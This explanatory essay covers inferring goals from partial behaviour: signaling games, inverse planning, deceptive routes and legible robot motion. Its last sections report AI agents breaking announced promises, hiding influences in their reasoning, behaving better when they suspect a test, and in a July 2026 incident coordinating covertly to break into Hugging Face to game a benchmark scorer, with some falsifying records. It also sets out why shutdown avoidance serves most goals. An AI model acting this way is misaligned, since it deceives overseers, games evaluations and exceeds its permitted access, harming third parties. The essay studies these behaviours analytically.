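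In a 2022 model by Mehmet Ekmekci and four co-authors, an agent can manipulate the signal that another party watches, and one type of agent is committed to fixed behaviour. In *Dynamic Signaling in Wald Options* (Cetemen and Margaria, 2024), both types of agent choose strategically. The observer watches a noisy path and decides when to take an irreversible action.

The main example is a potential entrant that watches the market price to judge whether demand is strong enough to justify entering. The incumbent always wants the entrant to stay out, so it sells more than it otherwise would, which lowers the price and makes demand look weak. It does this whether demand is weak or strong, and if it is patient enough, it always produces at full capacity.

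The entrant can still learn something, because the same output sells at a higher price when demand is strong. If both types lower their prices by the same amount, the gap between those prices may remain. Cetemen and Margaria point out that the entrant may still wait longer to enter, so consumers gain from lower prices but may lose from the delay in competition. They suggest that this may help explain earlier findings that airlines cut fares when Southwest Airlines first threatened to enter a route, and kept them low for long periods even when Southwest didn't enter.

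The observer's patience can remove the incumbent's incentive to manipulate. If the entrant becomes extremely patient while the incumbent does not, the entrant waits until it is almost certain. Deceiving it would then take too long to be worth the lost profits, so the incumbent goes back to its ordinary output. But if both become patient at the same rate, the manipulation continues.

An agent's attempts to impress can also hurt it. In a second example, an employer watches a worker's performance and wants to promote him only if he is capable. Both capable and less capable workers put in extra effort. The extra effort makes performance more informative, so the employer sets a higher standard, which reduces the worker's chance of promotion. A sufficiently patient worker who doesn't yet know his own ability would do better if he could commit to ordinary effort.

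### When some features of an action are hidden

Even an observer with a perfectly clear view may see only part of what an agent does. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) models a defender whose actions fall into groups, where the attacker can't tell apart actions in the same group. Because the attacker watches for a long time before acting, the defender can build a reputation for how often it chooses each group, but not for what it does within a group.

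A hypothetical port can illustrate Conitzer's numbers. Each day, the port authority opens either the north or the south gate and searches vehicles either lightly or thoroughly. A smuggler can see which gate is open but not how thorough the searches are. The authority's payoff is listed first.

| | Smuggler stays away | Smuggler comes |
|---|---|---|
| North gate, light search | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| North gate, thorough search | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
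| South gate, light search | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| South gate, thorough search | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the smuggler could see nothing, the authority would always open the north gate and search lightly, since this gives it the highest payoff whatever he does. He would come, and the authority's payoff would be 2. If he could see everything, the authority could open the north gate every day and search thoroughly on just over half of those days. He would stay away, and the authority's payoff would be about 6.5.

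When the smuggler can see only which gate is open, the authority can't make him believe that it searches thoroughly at the north gate. A light search there is always better for the authority, and he would never notice the difference. At the south gate, a thorough search is worthwhile if he comes at least half the time. The authority's best plan is to open the north gate with light searches on half the days and the south gate with thorough searches on the other half. The smuggler is then indifferent and comes half the time, and the authority gets 3.5 on average.

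On any single day, the authority would rather open the north gate. It opens the south gate because the smuggler is keeping count. He never sees the thorough searches there, but he can believe they happen because the authority has its own reasons to carry them out.

Partial visibility doesn't always help the agent. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier study a leader who can commit only to a set of actions, such as a range of output, and later chooses an action from that set. If the available sets are ranges that don't overlap, the leader does no worse than without commitment and no better than with full commitment. With other collections of sets, it may do worse than without commitment.

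The incumbent can apply Conitzer's reasoning to the entrant's building. Suppose it can see that the entrant has built a hall with the very dry rooms that battery production requires, but can't see what equipment the entrant has ordered. The hall would be a very expensive warehouse, so the entrant now has its own reasons to order the coating machines. If the hall would work equally well for making cells or storing imports, the incumbent can't infer the order from the building and has only the entrant's word that the machines are coming.

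## Inferring a goal from an unfinished course of action

When the incumbent inferred from the dry hall that the entrant would order coating machines, it assumed that the entrant was not wasting money and asked what the hall would be good for. This is called inverse planning because it reverses a planner's search for an efficient way to reach a goal. The observer sees a few of the steps and looks for a goal that would make them efficient.

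Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) used the idea to predict how people judge what someone else is trying to do. Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) showed that a computer can make such inferences with ordinary planning software, which searches for the most efficient way to reach a goal. In both papers, the goals are simple, such as reaching a place or arranging some blocks, and the observer doesn't infer why the agent has them.

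### A rule for partial routes

A simple rule captures most of the idea. The probability of each goal is proportional to

prior × e^(−b × extra cost).

The prior is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing any steps. The extra cost is how much the observed steps add to the minimum cost of reaching that goal. The number b measures how strongly the agent avoids waste. If b is zero, the agent's steps don't depend on its goal, so the observer learns nothing from them. If b is very large, a single wasted step almost rules a goal out.

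Suppose an agent starts at the point (0, 0) on a grid and moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. It is heading for either (4, 4), on the right, or (−4, 4), on the left. Both are eight moves away, and the observer thinks them equally likely. With b = 1, the rule gives:

| Moves so far | Shortest trip to the right goal | Shortest trip to the left goal | Probability of the right goal |
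|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Four up | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Four up, one right | 8 | 10 | 88% |
| Four up, two right | 8 | 12 | 98% |

The agent can complete half of its trip without revealing its goal, because both goals require the same four upward moves. The first move to the right then makes a trip to the left goal two moves longer, one out and one back. The likelihood ratio of that move is e², or about 7.4, in favor of the right goal. If b were 0.5, the same move would raise the probability of the right goal only to 73%.

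The distance the agent has already covered is the same whichever goal it has, so it cancels out of the calculation, and only the starting point and current position matter. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) use this to calculate the probability of each goal at every point on a map before the agent sets off.

The rule doesn't account for the other moves the agent could have made. Suppose a third goal is at (0, 4), straight above the start. A first move up doesn't lengthen the shortest trip to any of the three goals, so the rule leaves the probability of each at 33%. But an agent heading for a corner could also have started sideways, while one heading for the middle goal had to go up to avoid wasting two moves.

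Ramírez and Geffner allow for this by comparing the shortest route that includes the observed steps with the shortest route that doesn't. With b = 1, their formula raises the probability of the middle goal to 47%. In the grid with two goals, it gives the goal on the right a probability of 81% instead of 88% after the first move right, because an agent heading for that goal would make that move only about half the time.

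They tested the method on computer-generated plans, showing the observer a sample of the actions but not the goal. In one set of problems, the agent was stacking six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When the observer saw a tenth of the actions, the right word was always among those ranked most likely, but on average six words were tied. With half of the actions, about two were tied. In a set of delivery problems with ten possible goals, 30% of the actions were usually enough for the method to rank one goal above the rest. Because a sample can include late actions, an observer who sees only the first steps of a plan may need to see more of them.

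### How people infer goals

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in a similar way. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze with three possible goals, A, B and C. The animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

In some mazes, the dot went around the end of a wall. If the wall was solid, people thought A and B were about equally likely, since the path was the shortest way to both. If the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, they thought B was much less likely, because a dot heading for B should have gone through the gap. They were inferring the dot's goal from a route it did not take.

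In a second experiment, people looked back over a longer path and judged what the dot had been heading for at an earlier moment. In a third, they saw complete routes and predicted the next one. The table shows the correlation between people's average answers and those of four models of the agent, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the model assumes about the agent | Judging the current goal | Looking back | Predicting a new route |
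|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| It may change its goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may visit somewhere else on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last model does no real inverse planning, yet it did almost as well as the best one in the first experiment because most of the paths pointed clearly at one goal, so the latest move was enough to identify it. The model failed mainly where the latest move was ambiguous but the whole path was not, as with the dot that did not go through the gap.

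People also quickly switched their inference from A to B when the dot went around the wall and then headed for B. In the model with a fixed goal, such a turn could only be a movement error, so A remained the favoured goal. People seem to assume that goals usually last but sometimes change, which is sensible when judging an unfinished project.

These correlations measure how well the models predict people's judgements, not how often those judgements are right. The experiments were also small, with 16 to 23 people each, and the mazes were much simpler than a building site. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) reports a similar result for handling blocks. Sixty people saw an agent act on one arrangement of blocks and judged which of two final arrangements it intended. In other trials, they inferred actions. The GenEA model matched their answers with a correlation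 of 0.88, significantly better than the alternatives, including, again, a simple heuristic.

Agents also make mistakes that aren't random. Someone might fetch one key, walk to a door that needs two, and go back for the other. An observer who expects efficient behaviour could take the return trip as evidence that the person no longer wants to go through the door. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models agents that plan for a limited time, act, and then plan again. Its program extends its guesses about the agent's plan after each new action. The program inferred goals accurately even from paths that included failures and backtracking, and did better than earlier methods that did not model planning this way.

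### How long an agent can remain ambiguous

A designer who controls the setting may want to know how long an agent can act without revealing its goal. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, measure this by worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take while still on an optimal route to at least two different goals. On the grid with two goals, this number is four because the agent can move straight up four times.

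The designer can lower worst-case distinctiveness by removing some of the agent's options. If a barrier blocks the first move up from the start, the agent must begin by going left or right, so it falls from four to zero. Nobody is worse off, because both goals are still eight moves away.

Keren and colleagues use a similar example of an airport, where passengers are walking to either domestic or international flights and one well-placed barrier makes them choose a direction at once. They also wrote a program that searches for such changes without making any goal harder to reach. Given half an hour per problem, it found an improvement in 9% to 47% of problems, depending on the kind of task. In three of the four kinds, a successful change shortened the ambiguous stretch by about 3.4 steps on average.

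All of this assumes that agents always take a shortest route. Suppose they will accept trips of up to ten moves instead of eight. Without the barrier, an agent can go up four times, waste two moves and still reach either goal in ten moves total, so its goal can stay ambiguous for six moves. With the barrier, it can go right, up, left and then up three more times, which is also six moves, and still reach either goal in ten. The barrier therefore doesn't reduce how long an agent willing to make two extra moves can hide its goal. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (2015) extends the measure to agents that take longer routes, whether on purpose or by mistake.

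The incumbent can't put up barriers on the entrant's land, but a regional government could do something similar. If it issued separate permits for battery plants and warehouses, and required a permit before any digging, the entrant would have to reveal its choice before laying a foundation that could serve either. The entrant could still apply for the wrong permit and switch later if switching were cheap.

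### Motion that is easy to read

Agents sometimes want observers to know what they are doing. A robot that works next to people, for example, is safer and more useful if they can tell early what it is reaching for. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if an observer who knows the goal would expect it, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out.

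Suppose a robot's hand is 40 cm in front of two cups, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right, and the robot is reaching for the right-hand cup. The predictable motion is a straight line. With b = 0.2 per centimetre, the rule gives an observer 71% confidence in the right-hand cup when the hand is 20 cm forward. If the hand instead swings out to 15 cm right of centre at that stage, its whole path is 11% longer, but the observer's confidence is 91%. The robot has exaggerated its movement to make its goal clearer, though an observer who already knew the goal would have found the detour odd.

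Dragan and colleagues' experiments confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict. In a follow-up, *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far the robot could depart from the motion people expected. Exaggerating the motion within that limit made it significantly more legible to people who were new to the robot, but exaggerating it further confused them and made them significantly less confident that they knew the robot's goal.

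The simple rule misses this second effect because it compares only the two cups. If the hand swung 60 cm to the right, its path would be nearly three times as long as necessary, and the rule would give the right-hand cup a probability of 98%. But a person watching would probably suspect that the robot wanted something else or was broken. An observer should therefore check how well the best explanation fits, as well as whether it fits better than the others she is considering.

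Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, also tested these motions in a physical task that people and a robot did together. The results suggest that legible and predictable motion improved performance and made people trust the robot more.

Legible motion resembles a statement in that the robot chooses it partly for what an observer will conclude, and a robot with a different goal could make the same opening movement. It takes slightly more effort than a statement, because the hand has to travel a few extra centimetres. People can rely on it mainly because the robot has no reason to mislead them.

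### Routes chosen to mislead

Masters and Sardina study agents that have a reason to deceive an observer. In their example, a convoy is taking an important passenger to one of five places, and an enemy watching it will send an assassin once he knows which one. They distinguish hiding the real goal, by making at least one other goal look as likely to the observer, from showing a false one, by making another goal look more likely.

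On the grid with two goals, an agent heading for the right-hand goal can hide its goal by going up four times before it turns, which adds no moves to its route. To show a false goal, it can go up four times and then left three times. With b = 1, the observer is then more than 99% sure that the agent is heading for the left-hand goal. The agent then turns around and reaches the right-hand goal after 14 moves instead of eight.

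The false trail lasts much longer, but it doesn't bring the agent any closer to its goal before the observer finds out. In both cases, she starts to favour the right-hand goal when the agent leaves (0, 4), four moves short of it. Masters and Sardina show that each goal has a radius within which no route can deceive an observer of this kind. With two goals, and enough open space between them, the radius is

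(distance between the goals + distance from start to real goal − distance from start to false goal) / 2.

On the grid, this is (8 + 8 − 8) / 2 = 4. The radius matters more for the convoy than the length of the false trail, because the radius determines how far the passenger must travel after the enemy knows where she is going.

The positions of the goals can matter more than any trick the agent uses. Suppose the real goal is still at (4, 4) and the false one is at (6, 4), two squares beyond it. The formula now gives (2 + 8 − 10) / 2 = 0. The agent can take a shortest route straight to its goal, and the observer won't know which goal is real until it stops. A firm that wants only a warehouse is in the same position if a warehouse is also the first stage of a battery plant, because every step it takes towards the warehouse is an efficient step towards the plant.

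The radius depends on the observer expecting agents to be efficient and not suspecting a trick. If she knew that agents bound for the right often go left first, she would learn little from a move to the left. She would also be less sure of the right-hand goal when the agent moved right, so a reputation for trickery makes an agent's honest first steps less informative too.

### A message on a car and the car's own braking

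Pedestrians often have to infer a goal from a partial action within a second or two. A car that brakes steadily from 50 km/h to stop in 40 metres is still moving at about 41 km/h after one second. A pedestrian ahead of the car has to notice that difference from the front, where changes of speed are hard to see. A driver might wave the pedestrian across, but an automated vehicle may have nobody at the wheel, so engineers have proposed displays that show pedestrians when the vehicle is going to yield.

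In 2020 Anees Kaleefathullah and colleagues published an experiment that compared such a display with the car's motion. Sixty people each took part in 50 crossings in a virtual-reality room. The approaching car either drove on or yielded, starting to brake 33 or 43 metres away. In some of the yielding trials, a display lit up to signal that the car was yielding. It lit up one second before the braking began for some participants and one second after for the others. In the remaining yielding trials, the braking was the only sign.

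People trusted the car more with the display than without it, and those who saw it before the braking crossed earlier. A message that comes before an action can evidently give people information they can't yet get from the action itself.

On two trials, the display lit up but the car did not yield. The first time this happened, 35% of participants walked into the road. Whether they were used to seeing the display before or after the braking made no significant difference. Afterwards, their trust fell and they rated the risk as high.

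The participants who stepped out had reason to trust the display, which had been accurate on every earlier trial, so they had stopped checking it against the car's braking. Lighting up a display takes little effort, whereas a car that brakes loses speed and time even if it doesn't stop. When the two conflict, a pedestrian should therefore believe the motion, and about two-thirds of the participants at least stayed off the road. Nobody had a motive to deceive them, but a faulty display can be as dangerous as a deliberately misleading one.

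### Many goals fit the same behaviour

So far, the observer has had a short list of possible goals, such as two corners of a grid. Inferring a goal without such a list is much harder. Researchers often describe what an agent wants with a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and assume the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Inferring the reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

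In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that the problem never has just one answer. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every way of behaving is equally good, so this reward function fits anything an agent could do. Many others fit as well. Suppose an agent walks to the right-hand goal on the grid and stays there. It may value being there at 10 or at 20. It may also value some place 500 squares away, but not enough to make the trip. An observer who has seen only this walk can't tell these possibilities apart, though the last would matter a great deal if somebody moved the distant place close to the agent.

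In 2023 Joar Skalse and four co-authors worked out which differences between reward functions can't be detected from several kinds of evidence. For example, suppose an agent gains a point for each move towards a landmark and loses a point for each move away from it. If the agent values future points as much as immediate ones, the net points from a route depend only on where it begins and ends, so they don't change which route to a given place is best. An observer who sees only the best routes therefore couldn't discover that these points exist.

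Oddly, an observer can learn more from an agent that makes mistakes. If an agent always picks a red box over a blue one, she learns only that it prefers red. If it picks red 88% of the time, and its mistakes follow the same kind of formula as before, then

b × (value of red − value of blue) = 2.

She can infer the strength of the preference from the frequency of mistakes only if she knows b. If b is 1, red is worth 2 more than blue. If b is 0.5, red is worth 4 more. If b is −1, the agent tends to choose what it likes least, so blue is worth 2 more than red.

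The choices don't rule out a negative b, even though it sounds absurd. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made the general argument in 2018 that any behaviour could come from an agent that rationally pursues one set of rewards, one that does as badly as possible on the opposite set, or one that follows fixed habits and wants nothing.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these strange explanations, because they are about as simple as any explanation can be. The true account of a person, with real preferences and a particular set of human weaknesses, is probably more complicated. An observer therefore needs some assumption about how the agent's choices relate to what it wants, which she can't get from the choices themselves.

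### Watching the agent in different settings

One reply is that the ambiguity shrinks if the observer sees the same agent in several settings. In Baker and colleagues' third experiment, participants saw up to four routes that one agent took from different starting points to the same final goal. In some conditions, every route passed through the same out-of-the-way spot. A single detour could have been an accident, but after several, people expected the agent to visit the spot on its next trip too. They expected this more strongly when the detours were longer, and did not expect it when the agent was just going around an obstacle.

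In 2021 Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch gave a mathematical version of this reply. They showed that an observer who knows exactly how an agent behaves in two sufficiently different environments can recover its rewards, except for a constant added to all of them. They assumed that the observer also knows the formula for the agent's mistakes, including the value of b, so their result removes the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described but not the one that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

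The incumbent could use changes in the market in the same way. The table shows what the entrant would do under each of its four possible goals if one thing changed.

| Why the entrant is building | Cell prices collapse | The subsidy ends | The incumbent rules out a buyout |
|---|---|---|---|
| To profit from selling cells | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| To collect a subsidy for jobs | Continues | Stops | Continues |
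| To be bought out | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| To supply its parent's cars | Continues | Continues | Continues |

An entrant that keeps building after cell prices collapse probably isn't counting on profits from cells. If it also keeps building after the subsidy ends and the incumbent has refused to buy it, the best remaining explanation is that it wants to supply cells for its parent's cars. The incumbent could not have learned this by watching the site more closely before these conditions changed.

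The test works best early on, because an entrant with almost any of these goals would complete a nearly finished plant. Further spending on the plant therefore makes the entrant's next step easier to predict but its goal harder to identify. The entrant may also have several goals at once, or one that would change its behaviour only in a situation that hasn't come up yet.

Even observations from every possible setting cannot distinguish a rational agent from one that wants the opposite and always does the worst it can by its own standards, because the two behave identically. The difference matters to someone who wants to help the agent, though not to someone who only wants to predict its next move, since both explanations give the same prediction. Suppose the agent that usually picks the red box asks a friend to bring it whichever box it would like better. The friend should bring red if b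 is 1 and blue if b is −1, but cannot tell from the agent's past choices which value is correct.

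## What AI agents' statements and actions show about their goals

The friend who has to bring either the red box or the blue one could ask the agent which it would like. Researchers can ask similar questions of a language model, a program that learns to write by processing huge amounts of text. They can also give the model tools and a long task, then watch what it does. People usually call a model used this way an AI agent.

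### What models say they prefer and what they pick

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general with its decisions in concrete scenarios. For example, a model might say that honesty matters more than kindness and then choose to praise a user's bad poem. But if the poem is imaginary and the choice has no consequences, it is still a stated preference.

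*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) avoids this problem by making 20 models from ten providers carry out the tasks they choose. When the models could choose between a short and a long version of a task, they chose the short one more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. Among questions from people, they preferred explaining concepts and solving technical problems, and favoured questions that were well written or showed distress.

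These choices help predict what a model will pick next, but they don't explain why. A model might avoid long, tedious tasks because it tends to make mistakes in them, or because its training rewarded short answers. We also don't know whether a model gives anything up by choosing a long task, so we can't treat that choice as evidence of commitment in the way we can treat laying a foundation.

The gap between what models say and what they choose also depends on how researchers measure it. Many tests force a model to pick one of two options, even if it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed neutral answers instead. When models could be neutral about abstract values, their weak preferences dropped out, and the remaining ones were much closer to their forced choices in concrete scenarios. When models could be neutral in the scenarios, many consistently answered that it depended or that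 they had no preference, and the correlation between their stated values and their choices fell to about zero or below. Some of the apparent inconsistency may come from forcing models to choose.

### Promises in games

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models do what they have announced in six one-shot games with three to five players. Each model saw every player's announcement, including one in its own name, and then chose an action in private. On average, models contradicted their own announcements in 56.6% of cases.

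The models hadn't written the announcements, so this rate may overstate how much they lied. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements, using every possible combination so that all models faced the same temptations. Players had two possible actions in three of the games and six in the other three, so a model that ignored its own announcement would contradict it half the time in the first three and five-sixths of the time in the others. The observed rate is about what we should expect from models that give little weight to a promise somebody else made for them.

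The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Another model rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements, and for most of the nine models, that reasoning usually showed no awareness of breaking a promise. But in the games with two actions, when the models could gain individually by deviating, they did so more than 70% of the time.

Shi and colleagues argue that models which break assigned promises would probably break their own too. This isn't obvious, because a model that writes its own promise can choose one it means to keep. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), models play repeated games and make their own promises after planning privately. This design can distinguish a planned lie from a later change of mind.

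Messages could also affect play for reasons unrelated to promises. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) treats a message's strategic content, the mere presence of text, and the sender's name as separate possible causes. If any text at all made agents behave more steadily, an observer would be wrong to attribute that steadiness to what the messages said.

### What a complete record makes possible

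In some ways, an AI agent is easier to watch than a fenced building site, because the agent's developer can log every command it runs.

The developer can also repeat a run from the same point. The incumbent had to wait for cell prices to collapse before it could see whether the entrant would keep building, but researchers can make that kind of change themselves with an AI agent. Suppose an agent has just found a password that it isn't supposed to have. Researchers could restart it from that moment 200 times, telling it in half the runs that the password opens a server full of test answers and in the other half that the server has no answers. If it logs in 80 times out of 100 in the first case and 30 in the second, the answers are a large part of its reason for logging in, but it must have some other reason too.

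Repeated runs also let an observer measure the rates needed to calculate a likelihood ratio, whereas the incumbent could only assume them. The runs work less well if the agent can tell that the situation is staged.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This can reveal an agent's plan in advance, but it may leave out what actually influenced the model. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, added hints about the correct answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, compared with 39% for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An observer therefore learns much more from finding a motive in the reasoning than from finding none.

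### Goals that share their first steps

A complete log doesn't help identify an agent's goal if agents with different goals would have produced the same log. On the grid, both goals required the same first four moves, and for more capable agents the shared steps may be much more worrying. Money, computing power and passwords are useful for almost any project, and an agent can't finish most projects if somebody switches it off. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would therefore tend to seek the same things, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this idea instrumental convergence.

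Suppose an agent can either shut down, or keep running and bring about any one of 99 outcomes. If its goal assigns independent random values to these outcomes and to shutting down, there is a 99% chance that it does best by continuing. An observer who sees it avoid shutdown therefore learns almost nothing about which outcome it wants. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that in many environments the best plan for most goals is to keep options open.

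It is unclear how often real agents behave like this, because developers don't pick goals at random and many agents are bad at long-term planning. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also argued in 2024 that the theory supports fewer shared steps than Bostrom listed. He found that agents with random goals would tend to preserve their goals and their future choices, but he did not find a general tendency to acquire resources.

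An observer may learn most from a step that an agent doesn't take, as with a firm that stays silent. If 99% of agents that ignore their instructions would use a stolen password that helped with their task, compared with 60% of agents that usually follow their instructions, then using it is weak evidence that an agent ignores instructions. Not using it is much stronger evidence that an agent usually follows them, because 40% of those agents would leave the password alone compared with 1% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 40.

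### Behaviour that depends on being watched

An agent may leave the password alone because it suspects a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues had models rate how test-like transcripts were, using a mixture from tests and real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the one from a test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

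In a study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained models not to take "covert actions", such as secretly breaking rules or withholding important information. In tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. They therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

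Suppose a well-behaved model passes every test, while a second model behaves well only when it recognises a test, which it does 90% of the time. Passing one test then favours the well-behaved model by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Further tests don't always add evidence, just as a bluffer's further steps don't. Passing ten tests raises the ratio to about 2.9 if each is recognisable for a different reason, but leaves it at 1.1 if the second model would recognise either all ten or none.

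Vojtěch Kovařík and co-authors argued in 2025 that people who test AI systems should take into account that the systems may understand their situation and reason strategically. They recommended using game theory to check whether passing a test is good evidence of how a system will behave in real use.

Making tests more realistic does not always make them more revealing. Suppose a system can't distinguish tests from real use at all. It would gain 1 by misbehaving in real use but lose 20 if it misbehaved in a test. If q is the share of cases that are tests, it misbehaves when

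1 − q > 20q,

so when q is below about 4.8%. If 10% of cases are tests, the system behaves well everywhere. The tests have made it safe for now, but they can't reveal that it would misbehave if they became less frequent. If only 2% are tests, it fails the first one it meets, but by then it will probably have misbehaved many times in real use. A developer who wants to deter misbehaviour should therefore test often, while one who wants to learn the system's preferences may need to make it think that nobody is checking.

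### Whether there is one goal to find

Observers often assume that an agent has a goal and try to infer it, but a language model may pursue different goals in different conversations. In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed measuring how goal-directed an agent is by how much better an observer can predict its choices when assuming it has a particular goal.

Suppose an agent chooses red over blue 88% of the time. An observer who assumes that it prefers red but sometimes makes mistakes scores about 0.47 at predicting its choices, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. Now suppose the agent picks red 88% of the time when it works for a student and blue 88% of the time when it works for an engineer. If it works for students and engineers equally often, assuming a general preference for one colour predicts its choices no better than guessing. But if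 the observer allows the goal to depend on who the user is, the score returns to about 0.47. Whether the agent seems to have a goal therefore depends partly on which goals the observer considers.

Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) tested how fully models use their abilities to pursue goals that people give them. They measured how well each model did the parts of a task separately, used the results to predict how well it should do the whole task, and compared the prediction with its actual performance. Most models fell short of the prediction, and encouraging them had only a moderate effect. Observers should therefore be careful about treating an inefficient step as evidence that a model has some other goal, since a model with the expected goal may not fully use its abilities.

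### A break-in with two explanations

In July 2026, AI agents working for OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were doing tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can exploit weaknesses in software. To complete a task, an agent had to use one particular weakness to obtain a "flag", data that served as proof of success. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

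Hugging Face first had only the agents' actions to go on. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI tools to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Bruce Schneier's blog post *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions and its belief that the agent wanted to steal the test solutions instead of solving the tasks itself. OpenAI gave a similar first account, saying the models were looking for secret information they could use to cheat.

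This was a sensible guess, because the agents were taking a test and had broken into a place where the answers might be. But an agent that wanted to know how OpenAI would score its work might have stolen the same passwords and downloaded the same files.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed, and less by a wish to steal answers. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

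Their main evidence was that the agents already had a way to get the answers. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. So they needed to learn how this check worked and how to fool it.

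Many agents were also confident that their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that about 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. An agent assigned one of these programs had no legitimate solution to steal, but it might still hope to trick the scorer.

OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Someone who knew this but saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to explain why they broke into another company to cheat on a test they could already pass. The attack made sense only given the agents' false belief about the scorer, which investigators could discover from their messages and reasoning. An observer who sees every action can therefore still misjudge an agent's goals if she is wrong about what it believes.

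### How sure the investigators were

To study the agents' motives, Wijk and colleagues had AI tools read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when new arrivals peaked. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive found in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
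| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the first two motives, so Hugging Face's explanation was roughly correct. When limited to one main motive per agent, the tools classified about 60% under the scorer and about 30% under solutions or other runs. If a quarter of the first group belonged in the second, the two groups would be the same size.

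Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to distinguish. An agent that wanted records of other runs might have been looking for a solution or for clues about the scorer. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting. So there is strong evidence that agents wanted information about the scorer, but weaker evidence that this was their main reason for attacking.

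The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the transcripts. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, although the cases they found were small and obvious tests.

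Repeating some runs could have helped settle the question. For instance, researchers could have told agents that nobody would check their transcripts and seen whether they still attacked Hugging Face. But about 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had shut down and restricted after the incident, so the investigators could not run it.

### Promises and first steps during the attack

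The agents also had to judge one another's intentions, and their messages and actions were sometimes misleading.

One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own chance of passing but might help the others, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, pointing out that the first agent had little left to lose. In its reasoning, the first agent hesitated but decided to keep the promise, although Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that it did. The decision is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems, because the agent believed it had already seen its flag in a way that would make the scorer reject it. Even a selfish agent might therefore have agreed.

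In another case, an agent announced that it would try a risky experiment and report back, then sent nothing. The experiment probably crashed the agent, since its transcript ends right afterward, but its silence may have looked like a broken promise.

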